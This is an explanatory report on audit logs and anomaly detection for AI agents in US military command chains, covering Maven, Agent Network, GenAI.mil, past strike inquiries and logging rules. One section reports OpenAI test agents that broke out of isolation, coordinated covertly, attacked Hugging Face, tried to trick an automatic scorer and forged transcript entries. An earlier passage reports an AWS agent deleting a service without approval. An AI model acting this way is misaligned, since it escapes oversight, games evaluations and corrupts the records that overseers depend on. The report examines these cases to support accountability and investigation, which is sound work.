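# Audit logs and anomaly detection for AI agents in military command chains

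## What do AI agents do in military command chains, and what is an audit log?

An audit log is a record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the operator can later establish what happened and on whose authority. Banks log payments, for example, and hospitals log who opens each patient's file. Anomaly detection is the use of software to flag unusual behaviour in such records. Armed forces are putting AI agents into planning, intelligence and targeting work, where an agent's output can pass through several people and other programs before a unit acts on it. This gives them a new reason to want both audit logs and anomaly detection, because if the action turns out badly, somebody has to work out where the mistake was made.

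The command chain is the line of people and systems through which orders, reports and approvals pass, from the commander to the unit that acts. Soldiers call the work along that line command and control, which NATO defines roughly as what commanders do to direct and coordinate forces and make sure their orders are carried out. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, describes AI moving out of individual weapons and into the planning and command of whole operations. This makes record-keeping harder, because a planning tool contributes to a decision that somebody else makes, perhaps hours later and partly on other grounds, while a missile's guidance software does one job at a known moment.

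### Agents, chatbots and autonomous weapons

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, reading data and sometimes directing other agents. This distinguishes it from a chatbot, which only answers the user's questions. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) explains that an agent can take instructions and act on them, for example by replying to emails, updating software, or gathering source material and drafting a report from it.

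A tool call is a request that an agent makes to another system, such as a database query or a message. Tool calls allow an agent's mistakes to affect other systems directly, whereas a chatbot can only produce text. Breaking Defense describes a civilian case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which an Amazon Web Services agent named Kiro purportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a software service was to delete it and start over. The agent could do this without anyone's approval, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

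An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Trabucco and Larsen cite the Ukrainian Saker Scout, a drone that recognises objects by machine learning and that, according to press reports, has operated in a fully autonomous mode. They also describe two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, which analyse data and suggest targets to people. The agents that the Pentagon publicly describes are more like Gospel and Lavender than the drone, because they produce text, lists and recommendations. A recommendation can still lead to a strike. To explain it, an investigator would need records of everything and everyone between the recommendation and the strike, and the weapon's own sensor data would cover only the last part.

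### The main public deployments

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense has also styled itself the Department of War since 2025.

The oldest of its large systems is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for targeting and command. The system, developed by the data company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes a platform that combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence in a single interface, where computer vision models identify and categorise possible targets. Beneath the interface, a software layer that Palantir calls an ontology links each dataset or model to the real thing it describes, such as a building or a vehicle.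 According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, one component, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

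Maven is spreading quickly. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a licence agreement of October 1 then opened the system to every command in the Marine Corps, which had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). In principle, this should help later inquiries, because one platform could log a whole decision that investigators would once have had to piece together from several.

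On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which builds on Palantir's command-and-control work and adds agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a smaller firm. Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that officials want units to draw agents from a common network instead of each building its own.

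The Pentagon also states in the announcement that its Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That claim depends on what "select" means. If an agent reads several thousand reports and gives a commander three options, the commander makes the choice, but only from options the agent has already narrowed down. Only a record of what the agent discarded could show whether the narrowing was sound. In the announcement, the Pentagon promises testing, evaluation and oversight but gives no detail of what the network will record.

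GenAI.mil is much broader and more mundane. The Pentagon opened this portal to its roughly three million personnel in December 2025, first with Google's Gemini models. Grok and ChatGPT were added at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is authorised to handle sensitive unclassified data, but not classified data. Since March 2026 its users have also had Agent Designer, a Google tool for building agents. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) explains that users describe the agent they want in ordinary language and need no programming skill. They can then share the agent with colleagues, so the person who runs an agent may have had no part in writing its instructions.

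The latest user counts do not quite match. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), an official told a conference on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the portal, about 500,000 of them more or less daily. A day later, Stanley said that up to 2 million people used it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The number of weekly users cannot exceed the total number of users, and 1.7 million fits the earlier counts better.

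Reported counts of agents vary more widely. Breaking Defense reported that by mid-April users had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions, a session being one use of one agent by one person. That is about eleven sessions per agent, and since the popular agents account for thousands each, many others must have hardly been used. On June 26 the CDAO (2026) wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Within days Stanley was saying "more than 100,000", according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Officials round their numbers, so the difference may mean little. But checking that every agent leaves a log would require an exact list of agents.

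Much of what these agents do is staff work, such as drafting after-action reports or the "staff estimates" that set out what an operation would require. Users are supposed to review the drafts before submitting them. But an estimate can shape a commander's plan, so even an unclassified drafting tool may be at the start of a command chain. The Pentagon also intends to put the portal's frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them closer to operational decisions.

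A defence intelligence official with no direct part in Agent Network told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

### One request, followed through the chain

Suppose that an analyst at a regional command wants to know where a mobile missile launcher has gone since it dropped out of the satellite pictures. The case is invented, but it keeps to the kinds of task that the Pentagon has described in public. A record could be made at each of these points:

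1. **The analyst** types the request. A record here could hold the exact wording, the time, the analyst's identity and the data that the analyst's account may open.
2. **The agent** splits the task and hands the imagery search to a sub-agent, that is, another agent working under its direction. The record could hold the instruction that the agent wrote, which may differ from what the analyst asked.
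3. **The sub-agent** queries an image database and gets three possible sightings, the best of them two days old. The record could hold the query, the results and the dates of the images.
4. **The agent** drops the weakest sighting, combines the others with written reports and produces half a page with two options. The record could hold everything that went into the summary as well as the summary itself. Here the summary omits the age of the best sighting.
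5. **A staff officer** corrects a place name, checks the site against the list of protected places and forwards the page. The record could hold both versions and show which of the underlying images the officer opened.
6. **The commander** picks the first option. The record could hold what was on the screen, the choice and the time.
7. **The unit** receives the order, strikes and reports back. The record could hold the order as it arrived and the report of the result.

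Suppose the launcher had left a day before the strike. If only the last two steps were recorded, the file would show a commander approving a strike on a located launcher, and the failure would look like poor judgement or bad luck. With records from steps 3 and 4, an investigator could see that the image's date went missing between the search result and the summary.

A trace is the ordered record of one agent run, including its inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and hand-offs. In the example, the trace runs from the analyst's request to the finished half page. A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which authority for an action passes. The example has two delegation chains. Authority to search the imagery passed from the analyst to the agent and then to the sub-agent. Authority to strike passed from the commander to the unit, and no agent ever held it. An audit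 log of the whole decision has to cover both chains and link them. The trace alone is not enough, because the officer's edit and the commander's choice happen after the agent's run has ended.

Real chains can be shorter. During the Iran war, technical staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, fed its flight and cargo data into Maven and built a bot to go through the data. Vincent reports that the commander could ask each morning what had happened in the last 24 hours and get a summary, including the number of late movements, in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours on that summary, and the commander could have asked any of them why a particular late flight was missing. With the bot, someone would have to look in the trace, if there is one.

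### Debugging and evidence, review and detection

Engineers who build agents commonly keep traces for debugging. The reader is usually the engineer who wrote the code and wants to know why it failed. For that purpose, it is sensible to store one run in a hundred, truncate long outputs, turn logging off when it slows the system down, and delete everything after a week.

Each of those habits could ruin an inquiry. The run that nobody stored may be the one that matters, and the people who can edit the file may be the people whose conduct is in question. A log kept as evidence therefore has to record every event of the kinds it is meant to cover, link each one to a particular person or agent, use clocks that agree across systems, and be stored where the operator cannot change it undetected. This has to be designed in advance. At Transportation Command, the chief data and AI officer wanted a first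 working version of each tool within 24 hours, and his team built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the war. A team on that schedule has good reason to log for debugging and little time to plan for a future investigation.

The same records can also support review after an event and detection of unusual behaviour during it. In a review, investigators work backwards from something people already know or suspect went wrong, over weeks if need be, and can question the staff involved. During the event, software has no known or suspected fault to start from, so it compares the records as they arrive with a baseline (a description of normal behaviour). It flags any anomaly, meaning behaviour that departs from the baseline whether or not it does harm. An alarm can prevent an action only if it comes before the unit acts.

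Review and detection also tend to catch different things. In the launcher case, a reviewer comparing the search result with the summary would find the missing date. A detector might well miss it, because the agent searched images and summarised them much as it had the day before. If the agent had instead started querying personnel files while looking for a launcher, a detector could flag that at once, even if the reason turned out to be harmless.

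When there are only a few agents, people can monitor some of their work themselves. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, the commander of Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, says human teams check their agents' work daily and the command decides task by task what an agent may do alone. GenAI.mil was already averaging about 180,000 agent sessions a week in April, and at that volume software has to review most of the logs.

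## What have investigators learned from machine records?

No armed force appears to have published an inquiry based on an AI agent's logs. The closest evidence comes from two investigations into older military systems and a third into civilian AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 when they attacked another company. The three cases differ in how much the machines recorded and how much investigators could trust the records.

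### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after radar first detected the airliner. By then, the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

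The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system whose computers track every radar contact and control the ship's weapons. The computers also recorded their data on magnetic tape. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the tapes held the position, movement and identification signals of every contact, second by second. Analysts could also use them to work out which buttons the operators had pressed at the tactical consoles and which figures their readouts had shown. A courier took the tapes off the ship two days after the shootdown, and staff at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them on July 6. The laboratory copied everything except a fraction of one non-critical tape.

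Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, took his timeline from the tapes and then tried to place the witnesses' statements along it. On three points the statements and the tapes disagreed:

| | What the crew reported | What the tapes contained |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | Descending, in the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
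| **Identification signal** | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s | Only Mode III, code 6760, which the control tower had assigned to the airliner |
| **Course** | Off the air route and moving into an attack position | Inside the assigned air corridor, about three nautical miles from its centre line |

The tapes held two separate measurements of the airliner's altitude, and both showed it climbing throughout. One came from the ship's radar and the other from the airliner's transponder, a radio device that answers queries with a code and a height. The console data showed that the petty officer who reported a descent had a readout in front of him that would have displayed a climbing aircraft. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings, concluded that the man could not have been reading from it. With the radar track alone, investigators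 could not have ruled out a faulty display.

After the engagement, the crew also sent their superiors a written situation report in which they wrongly described the aircraft as descending. Without the tapes, that report and the crew's matching testimony would have been most of the evidence from aboard the ship.

The identification signal was harder to resolve. The airliner had sent only the Mode III code in reply to the system's queries. But an operator had seen the Mode II code on a separate device, and Crist accepted that the signal was real, although the device received it only once. In his review, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the signal may have come from another aircraft. The operator had aimed the device's query window at the area of Bandar Abbas, which was both a military and a civilian airfield, and the window did not follow the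 airliner as it flew away. The weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far. Crist called a source on the ground at Bandar Abbas "plausible" but said that nobody could verify it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* now states as fact that the operator attributed the signal of a plane on the ground to the one taking off. That may well be right, but the 1988 evidence shows only that it is plausible.

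Analysts also could not extract any data from the display system used by the captain and his senior officers, so they could follow the junior operators' actions much more closely than those of the people who made the decision. The captain's large screens could not display live altitude in any case, so he depended on what his officers told him over crowded voice circuits. Investigators had to rely largely on testimony to establish the timing of the reports of descent. A British warship, HMS Beaver, had recorded the radio warnings to the airliner and gave investigators the recordings. They also asked Iran for the airliner's flight recorder through diplomatic channels but never received it.

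Investigators also could not tell from the tapes why a trained operator had reported the opposite of what was on his readout. Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced that an attack is under way may reject data that contradict it. Aegis gave every contact a track number, and a later paper, *The Vicennes incident* (the misspelling is in the title), considers whether somebody confused the airliner's number with that of another aircraft nearby. If so, the crew could have been reading a real altitude for the wrong plane. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the recorded altitude of Flight 655 is compatible with either.

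The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude had mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and he issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed it to the captain without checking his own console. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information had been decisive, given everything else the captain believed and how little time he had. He recommended dropping the censure, and the secretary of defense did so. Both men had the same tapes, but they disagreed about the captain's reasoning, for which the U.S. Department of Defense investigation had only his testimony.

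An AI agent in the petty officer's place would probably have sent its report as text, which a computer can log exactly. The log would remove the doubt about what the agent reported and when, but investigators still wouldn't know what the captain saw and heard unless somebody recorded that too.

### The Kunduz hospital strike, 2015

On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130U gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 medical workers, patients and other civilians, according to Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There's More To The Story* (2016). The hospital was on the American "no-strike" list of protected locations, but the crew did not have the list.

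The gunship crew had taken off 69 minutes earlier than planned to help ground troops under fire, and nobody had loaded the list onto the aircraft. On the way, one of the aircraft's main communications systems failed. The investigation, as quoted in *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), found that the crew could then neither receive updates from several headquarters nor send them information. The Washington Times (2016) identifies the failed equipment as the satellite radio system for text and images. It adds that a ground commander had emailed the list, including the hospital's location, to the gunship, but the crew never received the email.

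An investigator who had only the commander's outbox would see a message with the right attachment, sent to the right aircraft, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that the crew knew about the hospital and fired anyway. An agent's trace can easily mislead in the same way, because a tool call that sends a warning can return "success" when the message has only left the agent's own system. To show that an officer received the warning, an investigator needs a record from the receiving end.

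A broken communications link can disrupt an operation and also leave a gap in the evidence. If a forward unit streams its logs to headquarters and keeps no copy, the log stops when the link fails, and an inquiry may later need to examine the missing period.

The military gave the case to three generals from outside Afghanistan and more than a dozen specialists, who relied at least partly on people's memories. An operations centre officer remembered seeing a sheet of paper with the hospital's coordinates when he came on shift, at least two days before the strike. Nobody had put that list into the plan that went onto the aircraft's computers. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as saying that the list "was available but not considered". The radio failure therefore explains less of what went wrong, and the email was a second chance to correct an error that staff had already made on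 the ground.

Even a working radio might not have prevented the strike. Government Executive reports, citing the redacted investigation, that the crew became disoriented, ignored rules of engagement and did not heed a warning. After the strike, the military decided to load the coordinates of protected places into aircraft systems before take-off. With this change, the crew doesn't need a working link to get the list, but preventing the other errors still depends on training and discipline.

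### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

The third case has far more machine evidence than the other two. It comes from a civilian laboratory, so it can suggest what an inquiry into military agents would be like, but it cannot show what military systems record. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

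The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to the technical report that OpenAI (2026) published in August, the company found on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face to have their credentials revoked and found that this had already happened. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts all along, but connected them with the attack only after contacting Hugging Face. Something similar could happen in a command chain that crosses services or allies, if each holds part of the record and nobody compares the parts.

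OpenAI's agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or did not act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it made this judgement after the fact, and the outside investigators did not examine it.

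Those investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based mainly on a copy of the main message board, where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run. The transcripts included the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces as it works.

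From this material, investigators dated the first message to July 8 and followed the agents' work as it moved from looking for ways to cheat on the test to attacking Hugging Face. They identified the agents that handed out assignments and estimated the share of assignments that came from one coordinator. They also found stated reasons in the chain of thought. The most common was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. Fogarty had no comparable record of the Vincennes crew's reasoning, although how far such text reveals the actual cause of an action is a separate problem.

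The first set of data was incomplete, which led to mistakes. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They did not learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually the coordinator's. By then OpenAI had supplied a fuller set, which the investigators judged to contain the vast majority of the relevant activity. A small part was still missing, and they could not explain, for example, why a large group of agents all stopped at about the same moment early on July 12.

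The investigators also had to allow for false entries in the transcripts. Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript list one command while the system ran another. In one run, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but it printed "SPOOFTEST" and returned immediately. The investigators found clear evidence of such false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones because their automatic search had missed some cases that they found by other means.

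The transcripts are still useful as evidence because they show the steps the agents had to take to set up the deception. An investigator who finds those steps knows where to start distrusting the entries. As far as Wijk and colleagues could see, the agents also failed to change existing entries. Some agents edited logs inside their own working environments, but OpenAI did not build the transcripts from those files. The agents apparently wanted to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. In doing so, they corrupted the evidence for a human inquiry, though they had no evident interest in misleading one.

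The three investigators also had too much to read, with more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A footnote in the investigators' report, quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* at the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description. The AI that analysed the transcript never plainly called this deceptive, and the investigators judged its account substantially misleading. When they had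 a second AI check, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem.

Other comments there criticize the terms of the inquiry. It covered only seven questions, which the investigators had agreed with OpenAI. Six resemble questions from an earlier METR post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI set the dates (formally June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the material was from July 7 or later) and could redact anything not already public. The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the activity. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, the full extent of the damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. One commenter concludes that nobody should call the report independent. That seems too harsh on the findings, since the investigators explained their limits at length, stood by their conclusions and got more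 data when they asked for it. But it is a fair complaint about the arrangement, because the company whose agents had caused the damage also decided which records outsiders could see. A defence ministry investigating its own strike would be in much the same position.

### The Iran campaign, 2026

The public has hardly any machine records from the most recent war. The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Klare puts the number of deaths at over 170, most of them students, and other accounts give figures from 150 upwards.

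The New York Times reported on March 11 that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) adds that, according to the reported findings, the strike relied on outdated targeting data. If so, the fault resembles the one in the invented launcher case, where a summary omitted an image's age. But the reports don't establish where the fault occurred. An old entry may have stayed in a database for years with its date visible, a later step may have hidden the date from the people who approved the strike, or someone may have seen the date and gone ahead anyway.

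The role of AI is just as unclear. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists the strike under a "purportedly" AI-enabled targeting system and describes Maven as part of the campaign's targeting workflow. Officials confirm that Maven was used in the campaign, but this does not show that it proposed this target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an analysis that points to old data, and finds that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. Neither account cites a log from Maven, and no system log or agent trace from the campaign appears to be public. So far, the evidence supports neither the claim that AI caused the strike nor the claim that it had no role.

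Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" (quoted in TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*). With good records, investigators could answer both questions quite quickly. A log of how the target entered the system would show its source and date, and a log of the approvals would show who checked it and what material that person opened.

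The answers would also matter legally. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, so its destruction was not a side effect of an attack on the nearby military base. However, an attack is a war crime only if it was wilfully directed at civilians or launched indiscriminately. To judge that, a court would have to consider what the people responsible knew and could foresee, and a record of what was on their screens would be some of the best evidence.

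On March 10 a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, but it had not done so by June, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defence bill that would limit Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation. The Kunduz inquiry's report, dated November 11, 2015, also took months to reach the public. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) announced its release on April 29, 2016. For a separate series of strikes on boats, the senators want the full unedited videos, which are original records. For Minab, as Amnesty describes the bill, they want only the investigation, which the Pentagon could publish without releasing any entries from Maven's logs.

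## Which rules require records of what an agent did?

An inquiry into a strike like the one on Minab can use only the records that someone chose or was required to keep. The Pentagon has separate rules for weapons, AI and information systems. The weapons rules probably do not cover an agent that recommends targets. The AI policies do, but they are too general to establish what an engineer should log. The closest thing to a firm requirement comes from ordinary computer-security controls, which are older than today's AI agents.

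### Weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the revision kept the original's basic structure and is valid for up to ten years. It may change before then. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

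CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a person to approve each attack, contrary to what people often assume. Developers of an autonomous weapon had to pass a senior review unless they were exempt, as developers of cyber weapons were. Human Rights Watch criticises the 2023 version because it still allows some waivers of that review. The review takes place before units receive the weapon, so its paperwork cannot show what happened in a particular attack.

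The clause closest to a logging rule was added in 2023 to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It requires designers to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre, in a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS, connects the addition with the rise of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

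The clause applies to technologies and data sources and does not mention events. A developer could arguably comply by documenting which images its engineers used to train a target-recognition model, even if the weapon stored nothing about any engagement. The word "appropriate" is also vague. The Department of Defense ties the level of care to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference, so a more dangerous weapon should be easier to audit, but the clause does not specify which entries a log must contain. Operators must also get clear feedback on the system's status. That helps them at the time, but the clause does not require designers to save what the screen showed, and on the Vincennes, analysts could not reconstruct the senior officers' displays.

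It is also doubtful whether the directive covers an agent that only makes recommendations. Such an agent is not an autonomous weapon, but Human Rights Watch points out that the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons. These include weapons that cue possible targets to an operator or rank them, provided that the operator still decides what to attack. Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender seems to closely match that description.

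But the directive covers weapon systems. If engineers built the recommender into a gunship's fire-control computer, the directive would surely apply. The same code is not obviously part of any weapon when it runs at a headquarters and sends its options to whichever unit is free. I expect the Pentagon's lawyers would treat it as planning software in that case.

 

If, as the Pentagon says, Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, it would fall outside the autonomous category, but it could still be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. However the directive is read, it does not cover an agent on GenAI.mil that drafts staff estimates. Human Rights Watch notes that it also does not cover anything the CIA operates, even though the agency has played an active part in armed drone operations.

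### AI policy

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI apply more widely, to agents that make recommendations as well as to weapons. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", but a system could meet it without anyone keeping a record of a single run. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, drafted the principles in 2019. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* proposed that technical experts should understand how a system works and how its makers developed it, including its "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". When the secretary of defense adopted the principles in February 2020, "relevant personnel" replaced "technical experts". That widened the group that has to understand the system, but the principle still concerns the system in general.

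In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense added six "responsible AI" tenets, which cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the product's life cycle, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. The most relevant part is a call for real-time monitoring. In 2022 the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review that the US Government Accountability Office published for Congress on October 14, 2026, explains that the CDAO provides guidance while the services and agencies carry out the work.

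The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says the 2021 document is a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets matter more for weapons, because when the Department of Defense announced the revised directive, it listed consistency with the ethical principles and the 2022 plan among the requirements.

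Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is mainly about speed. GAO reports that it set new timelines for AI development and directed the department to measure how new AI affects missions. It also redefined part of the older policy, so that responsible AI now means using models without vendor usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Mission metrics could give units a reason to collect data on their agents, but a count of how often an agent saved time would do little to help someone investigate one bad recommendation.

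A narrower Pentagon instruction on software development, in force since September 8, 2026, sets a much clearer record-keeping duty. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. For proprietary software, they may use only AI services that let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. If Transportation Command's staff built another Maven application with AI today, they would have to record which model they used, but the instruction would not require them to record which late flights the finished application left out of the commander's morning summary.

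Congress has added duties through the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires a cross-department team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. None of these duties supplies the records of individual runs that an investigator would need.

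Allied policies have a similar level of detail. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI should be understandable and open to review. Members apply it through their own procedures. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for the teams that develop and use AI. It particularly emphasises naming senior people who are responsible for the AI. That would help an inquiry find the right person to question, though that person might not know what an agent did at a particular time.

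### Security controls

The rules on information systems are duller and more useful. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, with a whole family devoted to audit. Four of its controls decide most of what a log contains:

| Control | What it requires | In the invented launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| **AU-2**, event logging | The organisation chooses which types of event to log and justifies the choice | Somebody decides in advance that an agent's database queries count as events |
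| **AU-3**, content | Each record establishes what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | An entry shows that the sub-agent searched the image database at 09:14 and got three results |
| **AU-10**, non-repudiation | The organisation has evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed a given action | The commander cannot plausibly deny having picked the first option |
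| **AU-12**, record generation | The system's components can produce records of the chosen events with the required content | Both the agent platform and the image database have a working logging function |

Federal law treats national security systems separately, so NIST's catalogue does not bind them by itself. The legal definition of these systems includes those used for the command and control of military forces, which seems to describe both Maven and Agent Network. However, the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets their security policy, adopts the same catalogue in its Instruction 1253. Which controls apply depends on how much harm would follow if outsiders read the data, someone altered the data or the system stopped working.

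These controls therefore probably apply to a recommending agent that the weapons directive does not cover. But an organisation can comply with them and still have a poor record of what the agent did. In the launcher case, the 09:14 entry has everything on AU-3's basic list but omits the dates of the images, and that omission was the whole problem. An organisation may require extra details in its records, and a good one would. Much depends on whether the person who chooses those details sees an agent as one more program or as something whose inputs and drafts also need recording.

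AU-10's phrase "a process acting for a person" describes an agent quite well. But GenAI.mil users can share their agents, so a log that records only who ran an agent could lead an investigator to someone who never saw its instructions. Separate controls cover log protection and retention periods.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint guide specifically on AI agents in May 2026. The guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is advice for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. Its worked examples are civilian, but the agencies note that agents already operate in the defence sector, and one of the agencies, the US National Security Agency, is part of the Department of Defense.

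The agencies treat accountability as a separate risk. An agent may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or pass work down a long delegation chain without its operators noticing. It may also act differently when given the same prompt twice, so investigators cannot count on rerunning it to reproduce a failure and fill gaps in the log, which sometimes works with ordinary software.

In one of their scenarios, several agents share the work of approving payments or updating records, and the result is wrong. One agent planned the task, another retrieved information and another acted on it, each within a limited role. The logs are fragmented, and nobody can work out which component or design choice caused the error. If the agents were recommending a target instead of approving a payment, the scenario would be close to the launcher case, except that the invented records in the launcher case were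 good enough to find the fault.

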